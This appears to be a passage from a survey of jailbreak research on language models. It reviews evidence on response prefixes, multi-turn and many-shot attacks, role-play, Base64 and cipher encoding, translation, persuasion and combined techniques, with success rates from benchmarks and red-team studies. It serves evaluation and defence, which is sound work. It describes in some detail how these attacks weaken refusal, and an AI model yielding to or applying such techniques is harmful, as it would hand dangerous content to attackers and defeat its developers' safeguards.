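A company that runs its own model can prevent users from writing in the assistant's turn, or it can check the answer as the model produces it. Anyone running a model whose weights are public can write the start of its answer and leave out the checks, so the safety of such a model depends mainly on its training.

Providers have differed in what they allow. In January 2026, Li and colleagues listed Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral among the companies whose interfaces let users supply part of the model's response or have the model fill a gap in a text. DeepSeek's official interface still accepted supplied openings in May 2026, when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine used it to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but supplying an opening succeeded 99.6% of the time.

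These rules can differ between models and interfaces, so evaluators should check the exact service they are testing. A harmless request is enough for this, such as starting the model's answer with the first half of a sentence about limescale. If the model completes the sentence, the service allows response prefixes. If the model starts a new reply or the service returns an error, a low attack success rate does not show how the model would behave with a real prefix.

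Blocking supplied openings would not have protected DeepSeek-V4-Pro from other attacks. In the same tests, Struppek and colleagues reached 100% with a jailbreak that needed access only to the user's message. The attack had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged. They estimate that it took about 15 minutes of effort, compared with 150 minutes for the response prefix.

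## Multi-turn formats

An attacker who cannot supply a response prefix can still shape the model's side of a conversation by choosing which questions to ask first. Multi-turn attacks have produced some of the highest success rates in red-teaming. But they also tend to involve more attempts, more skilled attackers or different wording than single-turn attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the extra turns.

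### Four arrangements

Divided requests and escalating conversations are easy to confuse. In a divided request, the user splits one request over several messages written in advance. One message might mention a kettle, another might say it has limescale, and the last might ask how to remove it. In an escalating conversation, the user reads each reply before writing the next message, perhaps starting with a general question about hard water and working towards the kettle.

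A many-example prompt is a single message containing a long series of invented exchanges. In these, an assistant answers other household questions, and the message ends with the kettle question. Bhardwaj and Poria's scripted dialogue used this format with only one example. Retrying means asking again, in the same words or different ones, until the model answers.

| Arrangement | Messages from the user | Earlier replies in the input | Attacker adapts to the replies |
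|---|---|---|---|
| Divided request | Several | Real | No |
| Escalating conversation | Several | Real | Yes |
| Many-example prompt | One | Invented | No |
| Retrying in new conversations | One per attempt | None | Sometimes |

Published attacks often combine splitting a request across turns with retrying after a refusal. An automated attacker may escalate for three turns, get a refusal, then go back a turn and try a different message. The right fix depends on which technique makes the attack work. If splitting a request weakens refusal, developers can train on split requests. If the gain comes from retries, they need to make harmful answers rarer on every attempt or limit the number of attempts.

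### The same content in one message or several

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) provides the best control for the effect of dividing a request. The researchers sent the same text to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, once as a single message and once split into several. They put each request into a word-substitution code, because uncoded requests had almost never succeeded in early tests, and included a key for decoding it. In the split version, the key arrived piece by piece and the coded request came last.

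The researchers labelled the results for 382 prompts by hand. On average, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split versions 24.1%. The difference was small, but the two formats did not always succeed on the same prompts. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the prompts that worked at all worked only when split, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split.

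These percentages rest on few cases. The Claude 3 Opus figures are consistent with 12 successful prompts, of which six worked in both formats, five only when split across turns and one only as a single message. If those counts are right, chance alone would produce a division at least as uneven as five to one about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each format. They acknowledge that random variation could have affected the size of the asymmetry but doubt that it explains all of it.

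The models also had to decode a request before they could answer it, and splitting made this harder for most of them. GPT-4 understood 77.1% of the single messages and 58.6% of the split ones. Among the prompts that a model understood, average success was 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for split ones. When a model understood both versions of a prompt and only one succeeded, it was nearly always the split version. GPT-3.5 understood a quarter of the single messages and a sixth of the split ones, so its apparent resistance to split requests probably reflects poor decoding more than better safety. However, the labellers counted every refusal as understanding, so the measure of understanding depends partly on the outcome it is meant to explain.

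Splitting also raised the success rate more when the prompt asked the model to reply in code. Among the prompts of this kind that the model understood, success rose from 38.6% as a single message to 54.1% when split. When the prompt asked for an ordinary reply, success rose only from 22.9% to 26.7%.

The split messages did little to build a cooperative conversation. In one printed example, Claude 3 Opus replied to the first fragments by pointing out that information was missing. The experiment therefore tests the effect of splitting a request across messages and does not show what an attacker can gain by gradually leading a model towards a request.

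### Many examples in one message

A prompt can also contain a long conversation that never took place. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled a single prompt with as many as several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added the request they wanted answered. Harmful answers became more probable as the number of examples, n, increased, roughly following a power law:

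−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−α)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer, and C and α are positive constants fitted to the results. The left side shrinks as the harmful answer becomes more probable. If α were 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples would halve the left side.

Anil and colleagues found similar curves when models learned harmless tasks from examples. This suggests the attack relies on a general ability to pick up patterns from a prompt, which developers would want to keep. Further safety training mainly raised the curve's starting point without flattening it, so an attacker could compensate with more examples.

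The model takes no part in the invented exchanges, so a prompt can weaken refusal this way without real turns. Real conversations may weaken refusal partly through the same mechanism, since each helpful reply becomes another example of helping. But a five-turn conversation contains only four earlier replies, and the many-example attack was weak with just a few examples. Attacks that succeed within a few turns probably have another explanation.

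Roe and colleagues found that adding more imitation reasoning does not always make an attack more effective, but they repeated one passage, while Anil and colleagues used many different examples.

### Human conversations, with and without the turns

Some of the strongest early evidence that multi-turn attacks work came from human red-teamers working with Scale AI. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (2024) reports that they succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests in conversations with models protected by published defences. Automated single-turn attacks had single-digit success rates against the same defences. The red-teamers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models trained to unlearn it.

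This comparison changes the attacker as well as the number of turns, because people wrote the conversations and programs produced the single-turn prompts. A skilled person limited to one message, or a program allowed several turns, might also have beaten the automated single-turn attacks. The result shows that the automated tests missed a serious weakness, but not that the use of several turns exposed it.

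In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested multi-turn attacks rewritten as single prompts. They took 537 successful conversations from Scale AI's study, removed the model's replies and put the human's messages, in order, into one prompt. They tried three layouts, two lists and one resembling computer code, and compared each with the original sequence of messages on four models.

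| Model | Original conversation | Each single-message layout | Any of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 points comes from the last column, which uses the most harmful of three responses, so the single message had three attempts and the conversation had one. With one attempt each, the single message did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in six, and the average difference was less than two points. On Llama 3 70B, all three layouts did worse than the conversation.

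Conversations kept more of an advantage over single-message versions when only the most harmful answers counted. Ha and colleagues' main measure treats a score of at least 0.25 out of 1 as a success. When they required a perfect score, the single message did worse than the conversation in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate was 31.7% for the conversation and between 15.6% and 22.9% for the three single-message layouts. One possible reason is that the model is asked to answer all the combined messages in one response, which leaves less room for the final request.

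When the turns of an attack were combined into a single message, irrelevant instructions that distract from the harmful request became more effective. Tactics that build on an earlier refusal became less effective, presumably because a single message contains no earlier refusal.

This experiment suggests that much of a successful conversation's effect can come from its content, even without separate turns or model replies. But the human red-teamers wrote their messages while attacking systems other than the four tested, so the experiment compares two fixed scripts. It does not measure how well a person would have done by responding to each model's replies.

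### How much of the gain is retrying?

An attacker who can continue after a refusal gets more chances to succeed, whether or not the earlier turns affect the model's later responses. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) used one language model to rewrite AdvBench requests and send them to another. After each failure, the attacking model read the response and tried again in the same conversation, until it succeeded or ran out of turns. The success rate reached 86% on Llama 3.1 8B, with a reported gain over single-turn attacks of up to 51%. If that gain is in percentage points and applies to the same model, the single-turn rate was 35%.

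The comparison of 86% with 35% doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the conversation and how much from repeated attempts. Extra turns can only help an attack that stops at its first success. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, without any conversation. The real rate would be lower, because some requests are much harder than others and fail every time. Even so, a fair baseline for a multi-turn attack is the same number of rewritten prompts, each sent in a new conversation.

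MT-JailBench shows how much the number of attempts matters among multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested five published methods on 159 HarmBench behaviours and four models. They first ran each method with its original settings and judge, allowing up to 50 interactions with the target. They then allowed at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Separately, they checked how often three different judges all agreed that an attack had succeeded. The results for GPT-5 were:

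| Method | Original budget and judge | Smaller budget, original judge | Original budget, all three judges | Smaller budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

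Under the smaller budget and stricter judging, the ranking on GPT-4o changed almost completely. Chain of Attack fell from first place to third, Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to fourth (last), and Crescendo rose from fourth to second. On the other three models, Crescendo finished first under these settings.

The methods' success rates fell for different reasons. Averaged over the four models, ActorBreaker's rate fell about 29 points under the smaller budget, X-Teaming's 23 and Chain of Attack's 20. Much of their success came from a wider search, because they can switch approach, restart or backtrack when a conversation is going badly. The smaller budget hardly affected Foot-in-the-Door, but most of its apparent success depended on a lenient judge. Requiring all three judges to agree cut its rate by 59 to 69 points.

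Crescendo's average success rate did not fall when it was allowed fewer attempts, and its rate on GPT-4o rose by five points. Fewer attempts should not make an attack more successful, so this rise suggests that results can vary by several points between runs.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts of Crescendo for parts of the other methods, one at a time. Changing how messages are written affected success the most, ahead of changing how failed messages are revised or how the method decides when to retry. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest methods under the controlled conditions, write each message based on the model's previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that using the replies may explain the advantage, although the methods also write messages differently in other respects.

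Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs of a whole conversation, using the same strategy each time with some randomness in the wording. X-Teaming used a new strategy for each run and improved more gradually. The two ended at about the same level, so retrying the same strategy was about as useful as trying a new one. A combination of parts from the two methods had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models, in a test with controlled budgets but only one judge.

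MT-JailBench shows that a large share of some multi-turn methods' success comes from search, but it does not compare them with a single-turn attack given the same number of attempts. Crescendo's stability also does not mean that it would work equally well with one try per turn, because ten interactions still allow a good deal of retrying.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the main evidence on the other side. It introduces a set of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns and reports comparisons in which each script had only one try. The conversations succeeded more often than single-turn prompts with the same harmful goals, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8%.

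Retries during the test cannot explain that difference, but the way Song and colleagues built the set might. They generated many conversations, tried them on several models, and kept the ones that worked. Much of the searching therefore happened before the test. The single-turn prompts came from a different generator, so the two groups differed in more than their number of turns. Picking the categories with the lowest single-turn scores also tends to exaggerate the improvement, because some of those scores will be low by chance.

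The scripts also succeeded more often with retries. On GPT-4.1-mini, the share of MultiBreak scripts that succeeded rose from 74.8% with one try to 88.4% with ten, as scored by one judge. The share for RedQueen, an older multi-turn set, rose from 58.2% to 93.0% on the same model, as scored by another judge. The choice of judge had an even larger effect on some models. For a small DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's single-try success rate was 83.3% under one of the two judges and 26.6% under the other.

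Retrying explains a large part of the gain for some attacks, but the evidence does not show that it explains all of it. With one attempt per format and closely matched content, splitting a request across turns raised average success by three points in Gibbs and colleagues' test, and folding a conversation into one message raised it by less than two points in Ha and colleagues' test. Neither result suggests that turn boundaries have a large average effect, although individual models varied. Both studies used fixed messages, so they could not measure whether adapting to the model's replies helps. MT-JailBench's component tests suggest that it does.

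To separate the effect of the accumulated conversation from the effect of extra chances and feedback, an evaluator could give one attacker ten messages in a single conversation and another attacker one message in each of ten new conversations. Both would read every response before writing again and face the same requests, model and judge. If the attackers did equally well, the accumulated conversation would have added nothing.

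Until such tests are common, reports of multi-turn attacks should give the total number of interactions as well as the number of turns. When an attacker can delete a refused turn and try again, the final transcript omits the failed attempts, so a successful three-turn conversation may have taken dozens of interactions to produce.

### Closed models in one turn and several

The networking company Cisco has published one of the larger recent comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies with 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% in the single-turn tests and from 7.9% to 88.3% in the multi-turn tests. These nine models show the main patterns:

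| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Amazon's three Nova models did much better against the multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models, yet it answered about a third of the single-turn prompts harmfully. The single-turn results alone would rank it far below GPT-5.4, which failed about three times as often in the multi-turn tests.

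The two tests used separate sets of attacks, so the gaps do not measure the effect of adding turns. Many of the single-turn prompts already used known jailbreak techniques, so they were not plain requests. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal. Their multi-turn conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, but the success rate is calculated per attack, so extra attempts do not automatically raise it.

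The two Grok results are easier to interpret because they come from the same model under the same evaluation. Turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-turn rate by ten points, so reasoning seems to have helped this model much more in conversations than with single prompts. This agrees with OpenAI's tests on o1-preview, where more reasoning made attacks harder, but it does not show what the model was reasoning about.

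Conley and Chang grouped the multi-turn attacks into five strategies, and success rates varied less by strategy than by model. Average success rates across the models ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. A single average for multi-turn attacks can therefore hide a model's weakness to one strategy, so Conley and Chang recommend reporting each strategy separately for every new model. They also recommend a manual review whenever the single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15 models.

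Cisco reports that in an earlier evaluation of eight open-weight models, the multi-turn success rate was two to ten times the single-turn rate on all eight, with a maximum of 92.8% on Mistral Large 2. The company concludes from the two evaluations that multi-turn vulnerability is a structural property of leading models. This is sound if it means only that some multi-turn attacks succeeded against every model, but the Nova results contradict the broader claim that models are always weaker in conversation.

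News coverage in July 2026 made these tests sound more alarming. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gives attack success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches the highest rate in Conley and Chang's May report, which is for Grok without reasoning and covers many kinds of harmful request, so it is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons or for any of the three chatbots named. The May report also gives no success rate for attacks that ended within five turns.

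### Safeguards that read the whole conversation

Many services run a separate guardrail, a model or filter that checks messages for harm. If it checks each message alone, an attacker can try to split a request across messages so that none looks harmful. Gibbs and colleagues found that giving a weak guardrail the whole conversation did not help.

The study tested NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, and its own simpler judge. Each ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and an attack counted as blocked if the guardrail flagged any message in it. The study also tested harmless coded prompts, including some with alarming words, such as a question about preventing domestic abuse.

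| Guardrail | Split attacks missed, each message read alone | Split attacks missed, whole conversation read | Single-message attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 50.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Own judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 27.2% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
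| Own judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

With GPT-3.5, both guardrails missed more attacks when they were given the whole conversation. With GPT-4, they missed none, but NeMo did this by flagging nearly everything, including 96.1% of the harmless prompts. The researchers' own judge flagged only 2.1% of those prompts, though it stopped more than a third of the harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

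The GPT-4 judge missed 14.1% of the attacks when they arrived as a single message but caught all of them when they were split across several. This is probably because a split attack gives the guardrail several messages to check, and one flag is enough to block it. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both guardrails often relied on shortcuts such as harmful-looking words, and the high error rates on harmless prompts with such words support that.

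These guardrails ran on old models and were tested only on coded requests, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Developers still have to balance missed attacks against false alarms, though, and a more capable guardrail model costs more to run on every message.

Ha and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. It classified 66.1% of the human conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% when each conversation was combined into a single message, depending on the layout. Combining the messages therefore made the harm easier to detect when the attacker had just one attempt. When the attacker could choose the best of the three layouts for each conversation, the share classified as safe rose to 71.0%.

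Developers can also train the model itself to resist multi-turn attacks. Song and colleagues tested two such defences, X-Boundary and NBF-LLM, and found that they lowered attack success overall but worked much less well against some categories of harm than others. An evaluator testing these defences therefore needs results for each category. The evaluator also needs to include harmless conversations on the same subjects, to check whether the model refuses only harmful requests or anything on the topic.

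## Role-play, encoding and other ways of recasting the request

An evaluator can recast a harmful request in a single message, a suffix or a long conversation, so these techniques combine with every prompt format. Assigning a role means asking the model to answer as a character, such as a retired plumber who explains how to remove limescale from a kettle. Phrasing rules control the wording of the answer. They might limit it to short words, forbid apologies or ask for a particular opening. (A requested opening differs from a response prefix because the model has to write it and can decline.)

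Encoding puts the request into a cipher or computer code, and translation puts it into another language. Changing the tense turns it into a question about the past, such as how people used to remove limescale. A user can also claim a purpose for the request, such as a school science lesson, or try to persuade the model to answer, for example by citing evidence or an expert.

### Two explanations from 2023

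*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why such changes weaken refusal, one of which it calls competing objectives. A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, a user might ask the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. It then tends to continue with the answer, because ordinary text rarely goes from such a phrase to a refusal.

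*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested 30 prompt types, including a plain control, on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, with responses labelled by hand. On GPT-4, asking the model to begin its response agreeably succeeded on 22% of requests, while asking it to begin with a simple greeting succeeded on 6%. Rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%, and reversing those rules succeeded on none. The two openings differ by only five requests, so chance could explain the gap. The two sets of rules differ by eight requests to none, which is better evidence that the content of the instructions matters.

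The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. A large model learns from its general training data to read Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. Its safety training probably contains few harmful requests in Base64, so it may understand such a request without having learned to refuse it. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, the attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude v1.3. Encoding only the request reduced those rates to 9% and 0%. Wei and colleagues infer that a model partly relies on the readable start of its own answer to recognise that it should refuse.

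They attribute the success of role-play and phrasing rules mainly to competing objectives, and that of encoding and translation to mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds claimed educational and research purposes to the competing-objectives group, and persuasion seems to fit there too. Changing the tense of a request fits mismatched generalisation better, if most harmful requests in safety training are in the present tense.

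### Predictions for more capable models

Neither explanation implies that larger models will be safer. Wei and colleagues expect competing objectives to persist at any model size because the conflict comes from what developers train models to do. They expect mismatched generalisation to get worse unless safety training expands along with the model's abilities. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests harmfully, but 91% of its responses were unclear because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 was less safe because it could read it.

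Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

Later results support the claim that size alone does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and safety across 32 open models. Larger models were less safe in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-distilled families, and safer in the Gemma family. But these comparisons are weak evidence of what better safety training can achieve. Three large models in Maple and colleagues' benchmark gave unsafe responses less often under attack than to plain requests, so a conflict between goals does not always weaken refusal.

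### The same requests in other words

SORRY-Bench's rewordings are a more controlled test of the two explanations. Xie and colleagues tried all 20 on eight models. The table gives the share of original requests each model fulfilled, followed by the change in percentage points for four of the rewordings.

| Model | Original requests | Role-play | Logical appeal | Caesar cipher | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
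| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 | +60 | +16 | +1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +4 | +52 | −14 | +22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | −4 | +38 | −21 | +33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +8 | +43 | −33 | +34 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 0 | +67 | −18 | +56 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +19 | +38 | −32 | −22 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +30 | +13 | −67 | −49 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +28 | +11 | −67 | −41 |

Persuasion had the most consistent effect. The benchmark's five kinds of persuasion raised fulfilment in 39 of 40 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The smallest increases were on Mistral and OpenChat, which already fulfilled about two-thirds of the original requests. Technical vocabulary also raised fulfilment on every model, by 8 to 19 points. Phrasing the request as a question lowered fulfilment slightly on six of the eight models.

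Encoding lowered fulfilment in 30 of 32 comparisons. Most of the models could not read the encoded requests, and Xie and colleagues counted nonsense replies as refusals. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o, the model best able to follow complex instructions. In 2023, GPT-4 had given unclear responses to 62% of requests in ROT13, a kind of Caesar cipher, and Wei and colleagues had suggested that a later model might read it. Mismatched generalisation would predict a rise in fulfilment like GPT-4o's 16 points when a model has learned to read a cipher but not yet to refuse requests written in it.

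The results for less widely used languages follow a similar pattern, except for GPT-4o. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat struggled with Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, and their fulfilment rates fell. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma understood these languages better, and their rates rose by 20 to 60 points. GPT-4o presumably understood them at least as well, but its rate stayed within four points of the original. The gap between ability and safety training can therefore close, at least for languages.

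### Where the explanations fall short

Mismatched generalisation does not easily explain why persuasion works. A logical appeal in fluent English is not an obscure input, but it weakened refusal more than Tamil did on all eight models, often by a wide margin. Safety training may have contained too few persuasive requests, but without an independent measure of what the training covered, any successful attack can count as evidence of a gap. Evaluators would need to estimate how far a prompt is from the safety data before testing it, and outsiders seldom have that data for commercial models. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

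The competing-objectives explanation does not predict which goal will win. One widely shared role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude v1.3, although both models had been trained to follow instructions and to be safe. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. That training seems to have been too broad, because Claude also refused a harmless request in these role-play prompts. It also did not protect against other attacks, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one tested attack got past Claude's refusal.

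*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the causes of these failures are still not well enough understood, and tries to refine both hypotheses by examining which kinds of language each stage of training covers. The hypotheses are useful for designing tests and suggesting what to repair, but they are too imprecise to predict a success rate.

### A ranking of 56 techniques

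Li and colleagues compared 56 jailbreak techniques on eight recent open models from seven families. Three groups were the most effective: role-play, injected instructions and suffixes found by automated search. "Injected instructions" here means phrasing rules and requested openings in the user's own message. (Elsewhere, "prompt injection" usually means instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page.)

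The role-play prompt that had failed completely on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 100% of requests to four of the newer models, including Gemma 3 27B, which ranked well for overall safety in the study. Another role-play prompt in the leading group had failed on every request to both GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. An old prompt can therefore expose a weakness in a new model even if it failed on earlier ones.

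Encoded text raised attack success far more on some models than on others. Three techniques involving Base64 raised it 4.4-fold on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, and two of them also raised it 4.1-fold on gpt-oss-20b when the model reasoned before answering. Both models were among the three safest overall, so these increases may have started from low rates.

These results do not show that encoding alone caused the increases, because the two techniques that worked on both models also included phrasing rules, a requested opening and a request for encyclopedia-style content. The third asked only for an encoded reply and left the request readable. A developer who saw only the label "Base64" might train the model on encoded requests without fixing the main weakness.

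"Role-play" is an equally broad label. A persona alone added little in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, and SORRY-Bench's role-play versions had little effect on five of the eight models. The popular role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tested also gave detailed instructions and told the model how to begin its response. These rules may contribute more to the prompts' success than the persona does.

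### Do the effects add up?

Wei and colleagues found that combining techniques worked much better than using them separately. Asking for a particular opening, banning refusal wording and encoding the request in Base64 succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests to GPT-4, and all three together succeeded on 56%. For Claude v1.3, the separate rates were 0%, 16% and 38%, and the combined rate was 66%. The combined rate was lower than the sum of the separate rates on GPT-4 and higher on Claude, but the difference on Claude was only about four of the 32 requests. A combination of more techniques reached 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude, and it did about as well on a separate set of 317 requests.

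*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesises that a model can resist several techniques used separately but still fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, tested that idea more systematically and found that most combinations did not help. They used a language model to rewrite all 520 AdvBench requests with 12 techniques, then applied the techniques in every ordered pair, 132 in all. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. A pair counted as successful only if both changes were still recognisable in the final prompt and

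ASR(A, then B) > max[ASR(A), ASR(B)]

where A and B are the two techniques. This is an easier test than adding up, because the pair only has to beat the better of its two parts, by any margin. Even so, only 5% to 14% of pairs passed, depending on the model, and no pair improved on its parts for all three models.

Some techniques were incompatible. When the first technique scattered symbols through the text, the symbols interfered with the second rewriting, and in most such pairs no prompt showed both changes. Other pairs kept both changes but were still ineffective. The strongest single technique, a fictional setting, succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests. Adding it after a weaker technique often worked better than the weaker technique alone but worse than the fictional setting alone. An evaluator who compared the pair only with the weaker technique would miss this interference and conclude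 that the two techniques reinforced each other.

The success rate for each pair of techniques covers only the prompts in which both changes survived, while the rates for single techniques cover all 520. If the surviving prompts contained easier or harder requests than average, the comparison is biased. Bugnot and colleagues excluded pairs with few surviving prompts, which makes the rates more stable but does not remove this bias.

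The two studies also built their combinations differently. Wei and colleagues chose compatible parts, since a rule about wording does not interfere with a requested opening. Bugnot and colleagues applied every pair automatically, including ones that made little sense together. Chowdhury and colleagues combined role-play parts that also stayed intact and reinforced each other. Techniques seem most likely to reinforce each other when each does a different job and leaves the others intact. Most random pairs do not meet that condition, but attackers have no reason to choose at random.

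### Persuasion and claimed purposes

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of influence from human psychology, such as authority and scarcity, also work on a language model. Across 28,000 conversations, GPT-4o mini complied with an average of 33.3% of matched control prompts and 72.0% of persuasive ones. Because the controls were matched, this is good evidence that the persuasive content mattered. However, the study used only two requests, one for the model to insult the user and one for instructions to make a regulated drug, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasion affects compliance with more dangerous requests.

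*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 630 questions about 76 types of crime, and a model scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On Gemini models, a set of five persuasion techniques did nearly as well as an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the replies. Past-tense versions of the questions scored lower than that attack but higher than the direct questions. The tests covered older models, such as Gemini 1.5.

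Persuasion did much worse in Bugnot and colleagues' tests than in SORRY-Bench. False claims about whether a request was ethical succeeded on 9% to 16% of requests, and fallacious arguments on 12% to 14%. Part of the difference may come from the requests, because SORRY-Bench includes topics on which developers disagree, such as legal advice, and a model may be easier to persuade about those. Bugnot and colleagues also counted a response as a success only if it was unsafe and served the original harmful intent. Xie and colleagues note that persuasive prompts can produce lists that look helpful but do not fulfil the request, which makes judging harder.

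In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained feasible attack-planning information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in under 12 hours on each (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Every service at some point refused, removed material or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO notes that the information was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours.

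In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the report, Brinsa (2026) writes that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four services, and then improvised follow-ups based on the replies. This suggests that adapting to the model mattered more than any fixed wording. GAO did not publish the techniques and the tests had no control condition, so readers cannot tell whether a claimed purpose, persuasion or something else made the difference.

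According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three fell short of its current policy. GAO assessed the information as a whole and found it viable for planning an attack. Both findings can be correct, because individually acceptable answers can add up to a harmful plan.

### Structure or content?

Encoding and translation leave the meaning of a request unchanged. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Tamil, its refusal depends on something other than what the user wants. The number and order of the request's parts also stay the same, so the difference comes from the wording, not the format.

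Phrasing rules and requested openings change the structure of a request by adding instructions to it. But Wei and colleagues' reversed rules had almost the same structure as the originals and had no effect. The added instructions let the user influence the answer, but their content determines whether refusal weakens. Role-play works similarly, but the scene may also change what the user is asking for.

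Persuasion, claimed purposes and changes of tense mostly change the content of a request. A question about how people once did something is partly about history, so a model may have good reason to treat it differently from a question about how to do it now. A claimed purpose can also change the right answer. Pharmacists and teachers ask about poisons, and a model that ignored every stated reason would refuse many legitimate questions. Tseng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone who asks their questions intends harm, though they acknowledge that some people would have academic or legal reasons.

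To test whether a model responds to the stated reason or only to the extra text, an evaluator can replace the reason with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same position. If compliance stays high, the reason was not what weakened refusal. If compliance falls, the reason affected the model's response, and the judge then has to decide whether the answer would be unsafe even for someone whose reason was true.

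## What these formats change inside the model

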